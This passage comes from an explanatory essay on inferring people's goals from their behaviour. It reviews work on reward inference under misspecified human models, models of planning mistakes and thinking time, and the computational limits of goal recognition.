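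The damage in this example comes from the size of the added numbers. If the bonus were 9 and the penalty for leaving 10, the gain would be a tenth of a point. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might solve the observer's problem, provided the true reward meets the restriction. Limiting rewards to a moderate size seems a natural candidate, and most practical methods already favour small rewards.

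They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann-rationality, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. For example, a man who hardly cares what he eats might take the snack 50.1% of the time if he slightly prefers it and 49.9% if he slightly prefers the meal. The two preferences are opposite, so their distance is 1, but almost any error in the record of his choices can make one look like the other. This result looks worse than it is because the distance ignores how strongly people care, and this man would hardly mind getting the wrong lunch.

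### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first theorem is negative. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability. They prove that if actions can vary continuously, then for any record of actions and any model, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The recorded actions are also the ones that this person was most likely to take.

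The proof places the model's error at the action the observer recorded. Suppose people choose a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, represents whether they like low or high numbers. Someone picks 0.9, so the observer infers a θ near 1. People behave as the model predicts, except that anyone whose θ is below 0.001 is a billion times as likely as predicted to pick a number from an interval 10⁻¹⁵ wide around 0.9. Even these people would do so less than once in a million choices, so the model is almost perfect. But an observer who knew about the exception would infer a θ near 0 from the choice of 0.9. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely in practice, which seems right, since the exception has to occur exactly at the recorded action.

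Their positive theorem rules out such quirks by assuming that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it can't become more likely again as that reward rises further. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence, where c measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward, so better models of people would guarantee better inferences.

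The assumption is stronger than it sounds. Taken literally, it fails whenever some part of the reward has no effect on a choice, because the probability of that choice then doesn't curve as that part varies. The value of the meal has no effect on the short-sighted woman's choice at the junction, so the theorem doesn't cover her. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

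The constants can also be large. For a person who discounts more steeply than the observer thinks, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in discount factors) ÷ ((1 − one factor) × (1 − the other)).

With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the bound is 80. The divergence in that situation can't exceed about 41 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. It becomes informative only for smaller errors or shorter horizons.

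The experiments are more encouraging than the constants, because in all of them the error in the reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on to a goal worth more, with a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some of these simulated people were impatient, and others underestimated the chance of slipping. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the unknown was the landing pad's position, and some simulated pilots were still learning.

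Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the ten, and gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the models approached the imitation. This is encouraging, but the error was bound to be low at the end because the last model was the correct one, and the observer had only one number to infer. A researcher who improves a model of human piloting by guesswork has no series of models known to end at the correct one.

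Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward fits the data best, which is seldom true, and measure error by the plain distance between rewards. A tiny reward and its negative are close by that measure but lead to opposite behaviour. The two groups are describing different tasks. When there are a few numbers to infer and the behaviour determines them, as with the landing pad, moderate errors in the model seem to do moderate harm. When any reward function is possible, nothing keeps the harm moderate. Inferring what a person wants in life looks more like the second task.

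An imperfect model can still be useful for a narrow purpose. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, which inferred the preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. The reward had 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Such a system needs to rank routes well only on roads much like those in its data, so it doesn't have to distinguish drivers who avoid a back street because they dislike it from drivers who have never heard of it.

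### Modelling people's mistakes

One remedy is to build human mistakes into the planner. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of error to the actor in Sequential Inverse Plan Search, who plans a little, acts and plans again. The actor may carry out an unintended action, such as dropping a block, or temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling.

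In the first experiment, 18 people (after two exclusions) watched 16 animations of an actor in the maze with locked doors and three gems, and said which gem it wanted. In one animation, as in the blue gem example, the actor wastes a key and can't reach the gem it wants. People recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the plan would fail. The model inferred the same goal, whereas a Boltzmann observer's inference shifted towards the only gem still reachable without keys. Across all 16 animations, the full model's answers correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87.

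In the second experiment, 27 participants inferred which word an actor was trying to spell with lettered blocks. In one example, the actor wanted to spell "pear" but first built "paer". Participants identified the intended word once its four letters were stacked, despite the wrong order, but the Boltzmann observer favoured "reap". That choice makes sense if the actor never misspells words, because "reap" is "paer" upside down and takes four moves to build from that stack, whereas "pear" takes six.

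The evidence is limited because the researchers designed the animations to contain the mistakes in their model and tuned each model's settings to match people's answers as closely as possible. Even so, the full model did slightly worse than simpler ones on some animations. In the maze, models that included only slips of action did better when slips were the only mistakes. In the block game, short-sighted plans wasted so few moves that the Boltzmann model could treat them as noise. An observer needs a model of planning errors mainly when the errors are large. The study also measures agreement with human observers, who could share a mistaken idea of how people plan.

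Thinking time is another clue to how someone plans. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) multiply the likelihood of the actions by the likelihood of the pauses before them in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*. Suppose that a short-sighted person at the junction decides quickly 80% of the time and a far-sighted one 20% of the time. If the woman takes the snack quickly, the probability that she prefers snacks is 0.61. If she takes it after a long pause, the probability is 0.79, because she has probably seen the meal and turned it down.

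To study how people pause, Zhang and colleagues had 100 people (95 after exclusions) play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. Before the decisive move, players thought for an average of 2.84 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.75 when it was hard. When two good paths led to the goal instead of one, the average rose only from 5.94 to 6.83 seconds, a difference too small to infer much from a single pause. The same people then watched recorded games and judged which of two goals the player had. They relied mostly on the player's actions, but timing mattered in some cases, especially when the actions were uninformative.

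Nine of the 23 puzzles in the playing phase had no solution, and players took about 15 steps on average before saying so. Those steps were purposeful, but the cost-difference method can't be used to interpret them because it discards unreachable goals at the start. People are less strict about excluding such goals. When asked to guess between a solvable and an unsolvable goal before seeing any moves, they chose the solvable one only 61% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues think that part of this may reflect a preference for easier goals in general.

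### Do human limits make inference easier?

If planning is so hard, people can't be doing it optimally. Alanqary and colleagues make this point in a workshop version of their paper, noting that eight blocks have about 400,000 arrangements and that nobody works out the value of each one. Planning is even harder in continuous worlds. Rawat and Rust cite a lower bound by Chow and Tsitsiklis under which, with three continuous state variables and one continuous choice, halving the permitted error multiplies the worst-case computation by 128.

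This suggests an argument for optimism. A person makes a plan using a limited amount of computation, so an observer could simulate that planning with a similar amount. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* mentions a similar earlier suggestion that the goals of people with limited foresight are easier to infer, because the observer can reason step by step instead of considering everything in advance.

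The argument is sound for planning toward one candidate goal. Goal recognition is PSPACE-hard because the observer has to know whether a plan exists, or how long the best one is. An observer who simulates a limited planner only has to find out what that planner would do before running out of time. But if the planner makes random choices, each simulation shows only one thing the person might have done. If the observed path had a one-in-a-million chance, the observer could need millions of runs to see it once. When the record of the person's actions is detailed, the observer can avoid most of these runs by checking the simulation against it step by step, as a particle filter does.

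The argument does not reduce the number of candidate goals. The dinner party host hardly plans at all, yet ten guests from a hundred neighbours give more than 10²¹ combinations of goal values. People's inability to compare that many options does not limit the number of goals they could have, because a simple procedure can have a vast number of possible results. Someone who settles 30 yes/no questions by tossing a coin for each does very little work and ends up with one of over a billion sets of goals. An actor's goals can also be hard to infer even when the actor's task is easy, as the cryptographic game showed.

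The observer also has to know the actor's procedure, or saying that inference takes "a similar amount of computation" means little. Zhang and colleagues built their planner to imitate people, but it predicted that players would take 36 steps to recognise an unsolvable puzzle, and the players took 15. The researchers suspect that online participants are impatient, which is plausible. If so, a good simulation has to model patience as well as search. People also act on plans they learned long ago, so simulating a chess master's quick glance at the board would miss years of practice. If the observer is unsure of the procedure, each possible procedure adds another set of hypotheses, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies again.

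Modeling an actor's human limits can spare the observer the heavy computation of planning, but it makes the observer's conclusions depend on psychology. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile in a maze or a block game, where a short search guided by a rough sense of distance describes people's planning fairly well. Nobody has a comparable procedure for simulating how people choose a career or a spouse.

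### Four kinds of loss

The errors that result from these shortcuts differ in what can repair them:

| Loss | Typical cause | Do more observations help? | Does more computation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true goal is missing | A short list, or too few proposals | They can show that nothing on the list fits | Yes, if it goes into proposing goals |
| The goals are in the wrong order | Rough estimates of plan costs | Often | Yes |
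| The observer is too confident | A wrong model of noise or planning | No, they can make it worse | No |
| A limit of skill looks like a preference | A planner that is better than the person | Only if the situations vary | No |

Missing goals and wrong rankings are the usual result of saving computation, and an observer with a faster machine can reduce both.

False confidence is harder to notice because the arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of successive choices as if each were new evidence, so a person who repeats one mistake seems to confirm the wrong goal every time. Comparing the model with the behaviour exposes the error only in some cases. On the plaza with the missing postbox, the path looked worse than random steps, which was a clear warning. The behaviour at the junction gives no warning, because a far-sighted snack lover with the right values would behave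 exactly like the short-sighted woman.

Mistaking a lack of skill for a preference most directly affects the person observed. An observer who assumes that people always choose the best action must attribute a planning mistake to a preference or a belief. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car buyers, from which economists concluded that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol would leave most citizens better off. If buyers failed to think ahead about fuel, economists using such a model could infer that they don't mind paying for it, which would change the estimate of who gains. Similarly, an assistant that believes the woman at the junction likes snacks will bring her snacks, whereas one that understands how far ahead she plans will tell her about the meal.
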